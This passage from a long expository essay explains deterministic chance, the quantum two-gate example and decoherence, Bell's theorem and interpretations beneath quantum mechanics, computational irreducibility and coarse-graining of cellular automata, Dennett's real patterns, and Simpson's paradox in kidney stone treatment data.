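The doubling also limits how far ahead anyone can forecast. The gap between two nearby values of *s* doubles at each step until it is about as large as the range allows, and errors in *x* grow at the same average rate. An error of 10⁻¹⁰ therefore grows to full size in about 33 steps, since 2³³ is about 8.6 × 10⁹. Measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only ten steps.

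Dividing the range of *s* into more intervals records more detail, but some randomness remains for any finite number of intervals. List and Pivato also divide the range into four or eight, and each interval still has two equally likely successors.

Someone who knew *x* exactly could predict every letter, so the record falls short of closure by one bit per step. A smaller gap of the same kind exists wherever chance appears above a deterministic level, because a coarse description can't be closed if the micro-state determines the next coarse state but the coarse past doesn't.

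### Chance relative to a level

List and Pivato argue that the probability of one half in this example is an objective chance and does not just measure an observer's ignorance. Their argument has four premises:

1. The laws of a system determine its possible histories, meaning the sequences of states it can pass through. The system is deterministic if each past has only one possible continuation.
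2. Objective chances are whichever probabilities best fit the role that chance plays in our thinking.
3. Coarse-graining the states also coarse-grains the histories. Two histories that differ from the start at the fine level can share a coarse past and then diverge.
4. The chance of a coarse event depends only on the coarse history. Asking for the chance of a B given the exact value of *x* mixes two levels and is a category mistake.

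The role in the second premise consists of six conditions adapted from the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer. Anyone who learns the chance of an event should expect it to exactly that degree, whatever else they know about the past. An impossible event has no chance of happening, and only future events can have chances between 0 and 1. Exact repetitions of a trial must have the same chances. The laws must determine the chances, and causes must normally make their effects more likely.

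At a deterministic level, no chance between 0 and 1 can meet all of these conditions, because complete knowledge of the past would settle every outcome. In the record of As and Bs, complete knowledge of the past letters still leaves both continuations open, and a chance of one half meets every condition. List and Pivato conclude that objective chance can exist at a coarse level even if the level below is deterministic. *Deterministic Chance* (Glynn, 2010) had already defended level-relative chance against Schaffer. List and Pivato go further by giving coarse events their own probability space, which does not include statements about the exact value of *x*.

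Schaffer accepts that such probabilities have scientific credentials but, according to Eagle's *Chance, Determinism, and Unsettledness* (2019), regards them as a kind of epistemic chance, which reflects what someone knows. This objection has some intuitive force, because a gambler who knew *x* could win every bet against one who relied on the supposed chance of one half.

List and Pivato reply that the objection erases a useful distinction by treating every probability above a deterministic level as ignorance. Before someone throws two dice, the chance of a double one is 1/36, and even a complete record of every earlier throw wouldn't change it. After the dice have landed behind a screen, an onlooker may still assign a double one a probability of 1/36, but this now reflects only ignorance. Complete information about the history of the dice, including how they landed, would turn it into 0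 or 1. Weather forecasters face the first kind of uncertainty about tomorrow's weather and the second about present conditions at a place between two of their sensors.

The reply does show that there are two kinds of uncertainty at the coarse level. It is harder to settle whether one of them should be called "chance", because that depends on excluding information about the micro-state, and critics see no reason to exclude it. List told Musser that an all-knowing demon could infer the coarse history only if someone told it how we partition the physical states. But for the record of As and Bs, the partition can be explained in one short sentence, and the demon would then predict every letter correctly.

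Eagle thinks the debate is stuck because each side uses "possible" in its own sense. He offers critics a different argument, that an outcome can have a chance only while it remains unsettled. If the past and the laws already settle which letter comes next, no chance is left. Defenders can deny that a determined outcome is settled in the relevant sense, but Eagle suspects they would have to give up more to do so than they did in replying to earlier arguments.

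In *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, Gebharter (2019) argues against List's related account of free will, using a probabilistic model in which physical determinism does make it impossible for people to act otherwise. Bhogal defends deterministic chance in *Difference-making and Deterministic Chance*. He argues that we need it to make sense of the idea that higher-level explanations are valuable because they cite the facts that made a difference.

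The frequency of one half, at least, is a fact about the map, and anyone can check it by counting letters. Einstein made a similar point about probability in classical physics. Musser recounts Einstein's example of a particle moving around a circle at constant speed, where the chance of finding it in a given arc reflects the symmetry of its path.

List and Pivato also prove that randomness at one level does not show whether the level below is random. Any random system could have a deterministic level beneath it. Its micro-state could consist of a book that lists the system's entire history, including its future, and a clock that points to the current page. Both follow an exact rule, but the sequence looks random to someone who sees only the current page. Conversely, adding an irrelevant coin toss to a deterministic system's state gives it a random level underneath.

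These are mathematical constructions, and nobody claims that such a book exists in nature. But real systems can also alternate between deterministic and random levels. When dye spreads through still water, classical physics describes the collisions between molecules as deterministic. One level up, each dye particle wanders at random. At the level above that, the density of the dye follows the heat equation, which is deterministic again.

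### Two quantum gates and a coin toss

In quantum mechanics, the Schrödinger equation determines exactly how a system's wave function changes, but the outcomes of measurements are random. For a qubit, the quantum counterpart of a binary digit, the wave function consists of two numbers called amplitudes, one for 0 and one for 1. The probability of each result is the squared size of its amplitude. Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can be negative or complex, so they can cancel.

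The Hadamard gate is a basic operation in quantum computing. It turns a definite 0 into a state with amplitudes 1/√2 and 1/√2, and a definite 1 into a state with amplitudes 1/√2 and −1/√2. In both cases, measuring the state immediately afterwards gives 0 or 1 with equal probability.

Suppose a qubit starts as 0 and passes through two Hadamard gates with no measurement in between. The final amplitude for 0 is (1/√2)(1/√2) + (1/√2)(1/√2) = 1. For 1, the two contributions have opposite signs, so the amplitude is (1/√2)(1/√2) − (1/√2)(1/√2) = 0. Measuring the qubit after the second gate therefore gives 0 with certainty.

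Treating the middle state as a coin toss would be wrong here. Whether the toss gave 0 or 1, the next gate would yield 0 half the time, so the prediction would be one half instead of certainty. A coin toss is the right description only if someone measures the qubit between the gates.

A qubit's probabilities fail the simple test for a closed description, because two micro-states with the same probabilities can lead to different coarse results. A qubit that starts as 1 and a qubit that starts as 0 have the same probabilities after one gate, but after two gates the first certainly ends as 1 and the other as 0. A quantum computer's program therefore has to keep track of the amplitudes, and for 50 qubits there are about 10¹⁵ of them.

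### Why a laptop can ignore amplitudes

A laptop also obeys quantum mechanics, but its digits constantly affect their surroundings. Suppose that, between the two gates, a stray particle ends up in one state if the qubit is 0 and in another if it is 1. The two contributions to the final amplitude for 1 then belong to different states of the particle, so they no longer cancel completely. The probability of a final 0 becomes ½(1 + *r*), where *r*, taken to be real here for simplicity, measures how much the particle's two states overlap. The result is certain if the states are identical (*r* = 1), and the coin toss gives the right answer if they are completely distinguishable (*r* = 0).

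Physicists call this loss of interference decoherence. It happens quickly in large objects because the overlaps multiply. If each stray particle has an overlap of 0.99, a thousand of them have a combined overlap of about 0.00004, and the probability of a final 0 is 0.50002. The particles only need to carry a trace of the qubit's value for this to happen, even if nobody looks at them.

A digit in an ordinary chip involves many electrons in constant contact with the surrounding material, so interference between the high-voltage and low-voltage states disappears almost at once. After this decoherence, ordinary probabilities describe the voltages well, and the gates restore them to clean digits. We can therefore describe a program on a laptop, including a language model, without quantum amplitudes, and quantum terms for such a model are at best analogies. The engineers who design the transistors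 still need quantum mechanics to explain how silicon conducts.

Quantum computers need the opposite conditions, so their builders isolate the qubits to prevent decoherence. They can't protect a qubit by copying its state, because quantum mechanics doesn't allow copying of an unknown state. Quantum error correction instead spreads one qubit's state over several qubits and checks relations between them, such as whether two agree, without measuring the stored state.

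Decoherence explains why ordinary probabilities work for large objects, but not why one particular result occurs. That question is part of the measurement problem and remains open. Several proposed answers describe what lies beneath the wave function.

### What could lie beneath quantum mechanics

Einstein hoped for a deterministic theory beneath quantum mechanics. Musser explains that Einstein saw the wave function as a collective description, like the statement that a fair die lands on each face equally often. The book and the clock show that a deterministic lower level is always possible on paper, but the physicist John Bell's 1964 theorem restricts what it could be like.

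A source sends two particles to distant detectors, each of which can measure along one of three directions, 120 degrees apart. Each measurement gives +1 or −1. For a suitable pair of particles, quantum theory predicts opposite results every time the detectors use the same direction, but only a quarter of the time when they use different directions.

Suppose instead that each particle carries a fixed answer for every direction. The particles always disagree when the directions match, so one particle's answers must be the reverse of the other's. Each answer has only two possible values, so at least two of the first particle's three answers must be equal. When one detector uses one of those two directions and the other detector uses the other, they will give opposite results. Averaged over the three pairs of different directions, opposite results must therefore occur at least a third of the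 time. Experiments have confirmed that quantum systems break limits of this kind, and Alain Aspect, John Clauser and Anton Zeilinger received the 2022 Nobel Prize in Physics for such experiments.

*New Prospects for a Causally Local Formulation of Quantum Theory* (Barandes, 2024) lists assumptions behind Bell's result, including that the answers exist in advance and that the setting of one detector does not affect the result at the other. Bell's formula also assumes that the hidden answers are independent of the choice of settings, since it uses the same distribution of answers for every choice. A deterministic theory that matches the experiments has to give up this independence or the rule against distant influence. Bohmian mechanics, in which a wave guides particles that always have definite positions, allows faster-than-light influences.

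The physicist Gerard 't Hooft wants to keep both determinism and locality. In his book *The Cellular Automaton Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2016), he proposes that the world is fundamentally a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to a fixed rule. His simplest model is a cogwheel that moves forward one position at each tick. This step can be written as a matrix that permutes the wheel's positions and meets the mathematical requirements for quantum evolution. The quantum description then includes superpositions and evenly spaced energy levels, although the wheel is only ever in one position. 't Hooft thinks the superpositions of real quantum systems are likewise tools for calculation.

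To match the experiments, he gives up the assumption that the detector settings are independent of the particles. He argues that experimenters and particles share a past, so their states are correlated. Changing one setting while leaving everything else the same could produce a state that the automaton never reaches.

Critics call this position superdeterminism and object that it requires a conspiracy. Experimenters can choose the settings with dice, a computer or light from distant stars, and the particles would have to be correlated with the choice in exactly the right way each time. The same argument could undermine ordinary experiments, because a tobacco company could claim that the random choice of which animals to expose to smoke happened to match which ones would have developed cancer anyway. 't Hooft answers that the correlations follow from the laws and the initial state, without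 a conspiracy. But nobody has derived the known particles and forces from such an automaton. His proposal does offer a test. He predicts that no quantum computer will outperform a hypothetical classical computer scaled down to the smallest lengths and times in physics.

Barandes (2023), in *The Stochastic-Quantum Correspondence*, instead puts chance at the fundamental level. He describes a system that always has a definite configuration and moves between configurations at random. The laws give the probability of each configuration at any later time, given the configuration at a starting time, but they generally don't give the probabilities for changes between two intermediate times. He calls such a process indivisible.

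In one of his examples, a system with two configurations is in its original one at time *t* with probability cos²ω*t*, where ω is a constant. The odds are even when ω*t* = π/4, and the system is certainly in the other configuration when ω*t* = π/2. No table of probabilities can connect these two times, because both starting configurations have even odds at the first time but end in opposite configurations at the second. Any such table would give them the same final odds. The two Hadamard gates work similarly. On this view, the qubit really is either 0 or 1 between the gates, but the laws relate its final value only to its initial one. If the environment repeatedly records a system's configuration, the recording times can serve as new starting times, and ordinary step-by-step probabilities work again.

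Every probability is the squared size of some complex number, called an amplitude, so one can rewrite a table of probabilities as a table of amplitudes in more than one way. *The Stochastic-Quantum Theorem* (2023), also by Barandes, proves that every indivisible process with finitely many configurations corresponds to a quantum system that evolves in the standard way.

*Quantum Systems as Indivisible Stochastic Processes* (2025) treats a quantum system as an indivisible stochastic process written in a different mathematical form. Barandes compares the two forms to Newton's and Hamilton's versions of classical mechanics. Newton's gives a clearer picture of what exists, while Hamilton's is more powerful for calculation.

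Bell's 1964 argument does not apply to this theory, because the results are random and the particles carry no fixed answers. In 1975 Bell extended the theorem to random results. Let *A* and *B* be the results, *a* and *b* the settings, and λ everything relevant in the shared past of the two measurements. Bell's condition, which he called local causality, is

P(*A*, *B* | *a*, *b*, λ) = P(*A* | *a*, λ) P(*B* | *b*, λ).

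In words, once λ is known, neither the distant setting nor the distant result helps to predict the nearby result. Every theory that matches the experiments, including textbook quantum mechanics, violates this condition unless it uses a loophole such as 't Hooft's.

Barandes accepts this but argues that locality should mean that no causal influence travels faster than light, which he denies Bell's condition captures. He defines causal influence through the conditional probabilities in his laws. Under that definition, he argues, two systems do not influence each other as long as they remain too far apart for light to pass between them. He also points out that Bell said in 1990 that the condition "should be viewed with the utmost suspicion".

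*Questioning the reasonableness of the quantum nonlocality debate* (2026) stresses that Bell argued directly that quantum mechanics violates local causality before he introduced any inequality, so defenders of locality have to answer that argument. Barandes answers it, but his claim to locality depends on whether his new definition of causal influence is a good one.

According to *Phase information and measurement in the Stochastic–Quantum correspondence* (2026), the correspondence must also allow both for definite trajectories and for the difference between a process that someone measures partway and one that continues unmeasured. In the two-gate example, if the qubit has a definite value between the gates whether or not anyone measures it, the theory has to explain why measuring it there changes the final result from a certain 0 to even odds of 0 or 1. The probabilities midway are the same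 in both cases, so they cannot explain the difference by themselves.

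## Patterns in systems that cannot be predicted in detail

The chaotic rule in the previous section is hard to forecast because nobody can measure its starting number exactly. Someone who knew that number could calculate the thousandth step without calculating the ones before it, because if the starting number is written as sin²(π*s*/2), the number after *t* steps is sin²(2ᵗπ*s*/2). In the 1980s the physicist Stephen Wolfram suggested that many processes have no such shortcut. A process is computationally irreducible if the fastest way to find its outcome is to run every step, so even someone who knows its rule and exact starting state has to simulate it or wait.

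This differs from the usual measure of a problem's difficulty, which is how the running time grows with the length of the input. *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) points out that Wolfram's question also applies to a single machine with one fixed input. Wolfram argued that irreducible systems are common in nature and that this is why physicists struggle with complex systems.

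### One rule table worked by hand

Much of Wolfram's evidence came from elementary cellular automata. Each of these is a row of cells that hold 0 or 1. At every step all the cells change together, and a cell's new value depends only on its own present value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can hold eight combinations of values, and a rule assigns an output to each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Wolfram numbered them by reading the eight outputs as a binary number. Rule 146 has the outputs 10010010, since 146 = 128 + 16 + 2:

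| Cell and its neighbours | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value of the middle cell | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the row starts with nine 1s and has 0s everywhere else. The spaces below only make the cells easier to count.

| Step | Cells |
|---|---|
| 0 | 000 111 111 111 000 |
| 1 | 001 011 111 110 100 |
| 2 | 010 001 111 100 010 |
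| 3 | 101 010 111 010 101 |

The leftmost 1 in the starting row has a 0 on its left and a 1 on its right, and the table changes it to 0 because 011 gives 0. The 0 just outside it has a 1 only on its right, and it becomes 1 because 001 gives 1. The solid run of 1s therefore loses a cell at each end at every step, while a looser pattern spreads outwards. From a random starting row, rule 146 produces a pattern that looks random.

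### What is proved and what is conjectured

Wolfram sorted automata into four classes by their long-run behaviour. Class 1 automata settle into a steady state, and class 2 automata produce periodic or nested patterns. Class 3 automata, such as rule 146, look random. In class 4, localised structures move across a regular background and interact in complicated ways. Wolfram conjectured from numerical experiments that most automata in classes 3 and 4 are computationally irreducible.

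Nobody has proved this conjecture, and it is hard to state precisely because computers of different designs can take different numbers of steps to do the same calculation. In *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) proposed a formal definition. Roughly, a process is irreducible if no method can reach its *n*th state without following the same path as a simulation. They proved that no computation of the *n*th state of such a process is faster than the simulation. One still has to show that a particular automaton meets the definition. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) cites work suggesting that whether a problem is irreducible depends on how one represents it.

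The best-understood case is rule 110, which belongs to class 4. In 2004 Matthew Cook published a proof that it is universal, meaning that with a suitable starting row it can perform any computation a computer can. Some questions about its future are therefore undecidable. For example, no algorithm can tell for every starting row whether a given pattern will ever appear. *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (Israeli and Goldenfeld, 2004) calls rule 110 irreducible for this reason.

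But undecidability concerns an unlimited future. Anyone can find the row after a million steps by running a million steps, and universality alone doesn't show that this is the fastest way. A 2006 proof by Turlough Neary and Damien Woods comes closer by showing that predicting rule 110 is among the hardest problems computers can solve in a reasonable time. If many processors could together solve this problem in drastically fewer steps, they could do the same for all the others. Most computer scientists doubt this is possible, but nobody has ruled it out.

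### Coarse-graining an automaton

If irreducible systems are common, it is tempting to conclude that physicists should give up looking for solvable models and just run simulations. Israeli and Goldenfeld reply that this assumes people want to predict every detail, when coarse information is usually enough. To find out whether coarse descriptions of automata are easier to predict, they tried to construct one for each of the 256 elementary rules. *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006) gives their fuller account. The procedure has three steps:

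1. Divide the row into blocks of *N* cells. Run the fine rule for *N* steps on every possible combination of three adjacent blocks, and record what the middle block becomes. Influence travels at most one cell per step, so nothing outside the three blocks can reach the middle one in that time. The result is an exact rule for blocks, with no information lost.
2. Choose a projection, which assigns each block pattern a symbol from a smaller alphabet, such as 0 and 1. This step discards information.
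3. Check that the coarse rule is single-valued. If two combinations of three blocks have the same symbols, the middle blocks they produce must also have the same symbol. If they don't, this projection fails and one has to try another.

The third step is the closure test described earlier, with one coarse step for every *N* fine steps. Israeli and Goldenfeld require closure to hold exactly and for every starting row.

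For rule 146, each block has three cells, and a coarse cell is 1 only if all three fine cells are 1. In the worked example, the starting row coarse-grains to 0 1 1 1 0, and the row at step 3 coarse-grains to 0 0 1 0 0. Rule 128, which gives 1 for 111 and 0 for everything else, also turns the first coarse row into the second.

The proof that this always works depends on how three adjacent 1s can arise under rule 146. The table gives 1 only for 111, 100 and 001. If the first of the three new 1s came from 100, the second combination would start with 00, so it would have to be 001. The third would then start with 01, and every combination starting with 01 gives 0. If the first 1 came from 001, the second combination would already start with 01 and give 0. So the first 1 came from 111, and the other two must have as well, because 111 is the only combination starting with 11 that gives 1.

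Three adjacent 1s therefore require five adjacent 1s one step earlier, seven two steps earlier and nine three steps earlier. The middle block ends as 111 if and only if all three blocks started as 111, which is rule 128. This argument covers all 512 combinations of three blocks.

Blocks of two cells fail with the same kind of projection. After two steps of rule 146, the middle pair in 00 11 00 becomes 11, but the middle pair in 00 11 01 becomes 10. Both starting rows have the coarse symbols 0 1 0, but the first leads to a coarse 1 and the second to a coarse 0.

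### Which rules have a coarse description

There are 2^(2^*N*) − 2 ways to project blocks of *N* cells onto 0 and 1, excluding the two useless projections that give every block the same symbol. That makes 14 for blocks of two, 254 for three and 65,534 for four. Israeli and Goldenfeld tried all of these. In a second search, they merged two block patterns and then merged others only as far as needed to keep the coarse rule single-valued. This search usually produced coarse automata with many more than two symbols.

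Together, the searches found a coarse description for 240 of the 256 rules, including members of all four classes. The 16 failures were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their variants with left and right or 0 and 1 exchanged. Israeli and Goldenfeld suspected that they lacked the computing power to find larger blocks that would work.

The number of successes is surprising, because a projection must satisfy very many conditions. With blocks of two, about a third of the elementary rules had a projection onto 0 and 1. Each block rule of this size is an automaton with four symbols, and only about one in 16 million randomly chosen four-symbol automata had such a projection.

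Israeli and Goldenfeld explain the difference by how much information it takes to specify the rule. A random rule for large blocks needs an enormous table, but the block version of an elementary rule is determined by the original rule's eight outputs. They conjecture that, because the block version takes so little information to specify, a projection is almost certain to exist for large enough blocks. Their evidence is numerical, and part of it comes from coarse descriptions that contain very little information.

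Later searches have not resolved the 16 exceptions. Magiera and Dzwinel (2014), in *A Novel Algorithm for Coarse-Graining of Cellular Automata*, used a faster method and found that the share of rules with a coarse description rises strongly with block size. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, searched for every way of coarse-graining one elementary rule to another with blocks of up to seven cells. Blocks of seven have about 3.4 × 10³⁸ projections, but the algorithm abandons a partly chosen projection as soon as it breaks a condition.

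They found 56 new pairs of rules, all with blocks of five or six and none with blocks of seven. Twenty rules still had no coarse description of this kind. Israeli and Goldenfeld had found a coarse description for 240 rules, including four of these 20 but not the other 16. The title of Dzwinel and Magiera's *Irreducible elementary cellular automata found* (2015) suggests a more definite answer, but Song and Grochow, who cite it, still list whether the 16 can be coarse-grained at all as an open question. They know of no general way to prove that a rule has no coarse description at any block size.

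Even such a proof would not show that the 16 rules are irreducible in Wolfram's sense. Every search has failed for Rule 154, yet it belongs to class 2, whose long-run behaviour is easy to work out.

### Detail that matters and detail that does not

Israeli and Goldenfeld distinguish two kinds of detail that a projection can discard. One kind makes no lasting difference to the system. With blocks of six cells, rule 146 has 64 block patterns, including two pairs in which the members of each pair lead to the same future after a few steps. Merging each pair leaves 62 symbols. With blocks of 11 cells, 652 of the 2,048 patterns are redundant. A coarse description that discards only this kind of detail still accounts for all of the automaton's long-run behaviour, so it stays as complex as the original.

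Other details make a large difference, but one that never shows at the coarse level. A row of 0s stays the same for ever under rule 146. If one cell is changed to 1, a pattern spreads out from it without limit:

| Step | Cells |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0001000 |
| 1 | 0010100 |
| 2 | 0100010 |
| 3 | 1010101 |

Three adjacent 1s can only come from five adjacent 1s, so they never appear in this pattern. After the projection, both rows contain only 0s at every step. Rule 128 predicts this correctly, but someone who uses only rule 128 can't tell a row in which nothing happens from one in which a pattern grows forever. Israeli and Goldenfeld call such details relevant. A coarse rule can be much simpler than the fine one only if it discards some of them.

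A description can be useful even when it leaves out relevant detail. Rule 184 is a simple model of traffic on a one-lane road, in which each 1 is a car that moves one cell to the right if that cell is empty. Israeli and Goldenfeld group the cells in pairs and record only whether each pair contains no cars, one car or two. These three symbols follow an exact rule of their own. They correspond roughly to empty road, flowing traffic and a jam, which a traffic planner would want to tell apart.

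### The coarse description of a universal automaton

Israeli and Goldenfeld also found an exact coarse description for rule 110, even though it is universal. Rule 110 changes a cell to 0 if the cell and its two neighbours form 111, 100 or 000, and to 1 for the other five combinations. It can never produce the sequence 01010. The middle 0 can't have come from 000, because the cell to its left would also have become 0, or from 111, because the first two cells would not have become 0 and 1. It must therefore have come from 100. The 1 that follows must then have come from 001, so the final 0 must have come from a combination that starts with 01. But rule 110 always gives 1 for such a combination.

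We can therefore use blocks of five cells and set the coarse cell to 1 for 01010 and 0 for every other pattern. After one coarse step, every coarse cell is 0 and stays 0, so the coarse system follows rule 0. This description is closed and perfectly accurate, but we learn from it only that no block contains 01010.

Israeli and Goldenfeld concede that this example is trivial, but still conclude that irreducibility is a poor measure of physical complexity, because coarse questions about an irreducible system can have easy answers. They also describe an automaton in which every cell holds a letter that follows rule 110 and a digit that follows rule 128. Ignoring the letters leaves a simple rule, but only because the letters never affect the digits.

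A better example in the 2006 paper is Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik's universal automaton with 14 symbols, which leaves some entries in its rule table open. If these entries are filled so that the cell keeps its value, pairs of cells have a coarse description with four symbols that never change. This description includes three kinds of persistent structure and leaves out the more complicated activity around them.

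Rule 110 also has coarse descriptions that discard only irrelevant detail. With blocks of 12 cells, a description can leave out 1,131 of the 4,096 possible patterns. The automaton then takes less computation to run but remains undecidable. Wolfram had allowed for such reductions, which he called "superficial reducibility".

*Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) goes further, arguing that irreducibility reflects a failure to identify the right variables. Its example is the simple gas law, which emerges from the chaotic motion of air molecules. The gas law does show that some coarse questions about a complicated system have simple answers, but a simple coarse description may not answer the question one wanted to ask. For example, if the starting row of rule 110 encodes a long calculation, the coarse description, rule 0, can't be used to find the result.

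A coarse level can also be more complicated than the rules beneath it. *A repeating sequence of simple rules creates a universal computer* (Noronha, 2026) assigns three different rules to the cells of a row in a repeating order. Each rule alone soon produces a frozen or oscillating pattern. But if each 0 is encoded as the block 100 and each 1 as 000, three steps of the mixture exactly reproduce one step of rule 110, which is universal, so the mixture is universal too.

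This relation is weaker than Israeli and Goldenfeld's because it holds only for rows written in this code. Between 91 and 100 per cent of runs from random starting rows of at least 256 blocks eventually settled into the code. When Noronha added random errors, the density of boundaries between out-of-step regions grew with the square root of the error rate. He estimates that a row of 100 blocks stays free of such boundaries only if the error rate is below about 16 in a million per cell per step.

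### Patterns as compression

A coarse description therefore needs more than closure to be worth having. In *Real Patterns*, which is mainly about whether beliefs are real, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991) proposed a criterion that doesn't require a pattern to be exact. He compared beliefs to centres of gravity, which are abstract but useful in physics. He contrasted these with his "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he had ever lost, which is equally well defined but useless.

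To explain what makes a pattern real, Dennett printed six pictures, each made of ten rows of ninety dots. A program filled each row with ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on, which produced five black bars. It also added random errors, more in some pictures than in others. The bars are almost perfect in one picture and impossible to see in another, though the same program made both.

A bit map lists the colour of every dot and takes 900 bits. One can also transmit a picture by describing the bars and then listing the dots that don't fit. Dennett holds that data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than the bit map, whether or not anyone can come up with it. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin had defined a random series as one with no such shorter description.

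How much the bars save depends on the number of errors. It takes about 10 bits to give the position of one dot among 900. If 1 per cent of the dots are wrong, listing the nine exceptions takes about 90 bits, plus a few more to describe the bars. If a quarter are wrong, the list takes 2,250 bits and is much longer than the bit map. A better code can still save space. For a proportion *p* of errors at random positions, information theory gives the lowest possible average cost per dot as

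−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits.

This comes to about 73 bits for the whole picture if 1 per cent of the dots are wrong, and about 730 if a quarter are. The bars are a real pattern in both cases. If half the dots are wrong, the total is 900 bits and there is no pattern left.

By this criterion, the absence of 01010 in rule 110 is also a real pattern, but a very slight one. Someone who knows about it can encode a long row using about 96 bits for every 100 cells, a saving of 4 per cent. Because compression comes in degrees, it is a better guide to a pattern's value than a pass-or-fail test of a coarse description.

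### The glider

Dennett's other main example comes from the Game of Life, a two-dimensional automaton invented by the mathematician John Conway. Each cell is alive or dead and has eight neighbours. A live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. A glider is a group of five live cells that returns to its original shape every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal.

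A bit map of a grid of 100 by 100 cells takes 10,000 bits. If the grid contains only a glider, 18 bits are enough to give its position, direction and current shape. The same 18 bits are enough to predict its behaviour without applying the rule to a single cell. After 40 steps, it will be ten cells further along.

The Game of Life can carry out any computation that a computer can, so no algorithm can predict the fate of every starting pattern. A glider is still easy to predict as long as nothing gets in its way. If it hits another group of live cells, one has to go back to the rule for individual cells or know from experience how such collisions turn out. Predictions based on gliders are therefore fast but risky, and Dennett thinks the same is true of predicting people's behaviour from their beliefs and desires.

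*Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems* (2023) suggests coarse-graining the grid into blocks of three by three cells, so that a glider becomes a single cell moving diagonally. This discards the glider's changes of shape, which may not matter at the larger scale. The coarse-grained version would fail Israeli and Goldenfeld's test as a description of the whole grid, because the outcome of a collision can depend on a glider's exact shape and timing. Dennett's criterion allows such exceptions, provided that listing them doesn't take more space than the pattern saves.

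### Does a pattern depend on the observer?

One objection is that this makes reality depend on who is looking and why, and Dennett accepts part of it. People easily see the bars in his pictures, but would probably miss them if the dots were translated into a string of digits and letters. Someone who only needs to know that a picture shows bars with 25 per cent noise will treat two such pictures as the same even if their dots differ, while someone restoring a damaged original will care about every dot. Dennett also allows that two people may see different patterns in the same data, accept different amounts of noise, and both do well by betting on what they see.

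He argues that the patterns themselves do not depend on the observer, because the shorter description exists whether or not anyone finds it. The bars, for example, are still in the data after someone rewrites them as digits.

McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, objects that one can split any data set into a pattern and a remainder in infinitely many ways, and that scientists use many of these splits. The sea surface, for example, is about 20 kilometres further from the Earth's centre at the equator than at the poles because the Earth rotates. Relative to that flattened shape, it is also some 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka because of differences in gravity. Tides, currents and winds add smaller patterns, so the data that count as noise for one pattern are evidence for another.

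Dennett said real patterns must be economical and hold for new data. The philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross later tightened these criteria. McAllister thinks even the stricter criteria fail to separate real patterns from spurious ones, and concludes that if any pattern is real, all of them are.

His examples show that one set of data can contain many real patterns, but compression still rules out most ways of splitting it. Recording sea heights to the nearest 10 centimetres over a range of 20 kilometres takes about 18 bits per measurement. Subtracting the effect of the Earth's rotation reduces the range to a couple of hundred metres, which takes about 11 bits. Subtracting a list of random numbers instead would save nothing, since one would have to transmit the list as well.

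Another reply, from Millhouse (2021), is that if a physical system really has a pattern, a short program can read the pattern off it. A few lines of code can find a glider on a grid and report its position. One could also match the movements of molecules in a wall to the moves of a chess game, but the program would need a long list pairing arrangements of molecules with moves, so the chess game would come from the program rather than the wall.

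Israeli and Goldenfeld reach a similar compromise for automata, and note that it agrees with Shalizi and Moore's view of macro-states. The rule determines which projections work, and people choose among them based on what they want to know. With rule 146, someone interested in large solid regions can use rule 128 and ignore everything smaller, but following the fine patterns as well requires keeping at least 62 of the 64 patterns in a block of six, which simplifies the description very little.

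## How a pattern that holds on average fails in detail

In Dennett's pictures the wrong dots fall at random, so a guess that a dot inside a black bar is black will be wrong about equally often in every part of the picture. The exceptions to a coarse pattern are often spread less evenly. A pattern can be true of a whole population but false of every group in it. It can hold until somebody disturbs the system in a particular way, or hold for nearly every micro-state but fail for those that some process has selected.

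### Mixed groups: two treatments for kidney stones

Charig, Webb and colleagues (1986), in *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi by open surgery, percutaneous nephrolithotomy*, compared several ways of removing kidney stones. They counted a treatment as successful if, after three months, the stones had gone or measured less than 2 mm. Open surgery succeeded in 273 of 350 patients (78 per cent). Percutaneous nephrolithotomy, in which the surgeon extracts the stone through a small incision, succeeded in 289 of 350 (83 per cent) and cost about half as much.

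*Confounding and Simpson's paradox* (Julious and Mullee, 1994) later used these patients to illustrate how an association in a whole population can reverse within groups, in this case patients with small stones and patients with large stones.

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

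A did better for small stones and for large ones, but worse overall. Bottou (2018), in *Confounding*, explains that doctors tried to avoid open surgery unless the stones were very large, so B got the easier cases. Each overall rate is an average of the two group rates, weighted by how many patients of each kind received the treatment:

A: 0.249 × 93.1% + 0.751 × 73.0% = 78.0%

B: 0.771 × 86.7% + 0.229 × 68.8% = 82.6%

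A reversal requires overlapping group rates as well as different weights, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021). If A's success rate for large stones had been higher than B's for small ones, A would have had the higher overall rate with any mixture of patients. But A's rate for large stones was 73 per cent and B's for small stones was 87 per cent, so the overall result depends on the mixture. Of all 700 patients, 51 per cent had small stones. If both treatments had received that mixture and kept their group rates, A would have succeeded in 83.3 per cent of cases and B in 77.9 per cent, almost exactly the reverse of the actual overall figures.

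The overall figures are still correct, and a health service that expects doctors to go on choosing treatments as before can use them to predict next year's results. But they mislead a patient choosing between the treatments, because choosing B does not make the patient's stone any smaller.

### Why the numbers cannot decide which table to use

Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, shows that the finer table is not always the better guide, using cases in which the third variable is something the treatment changes, such as blood pressure.

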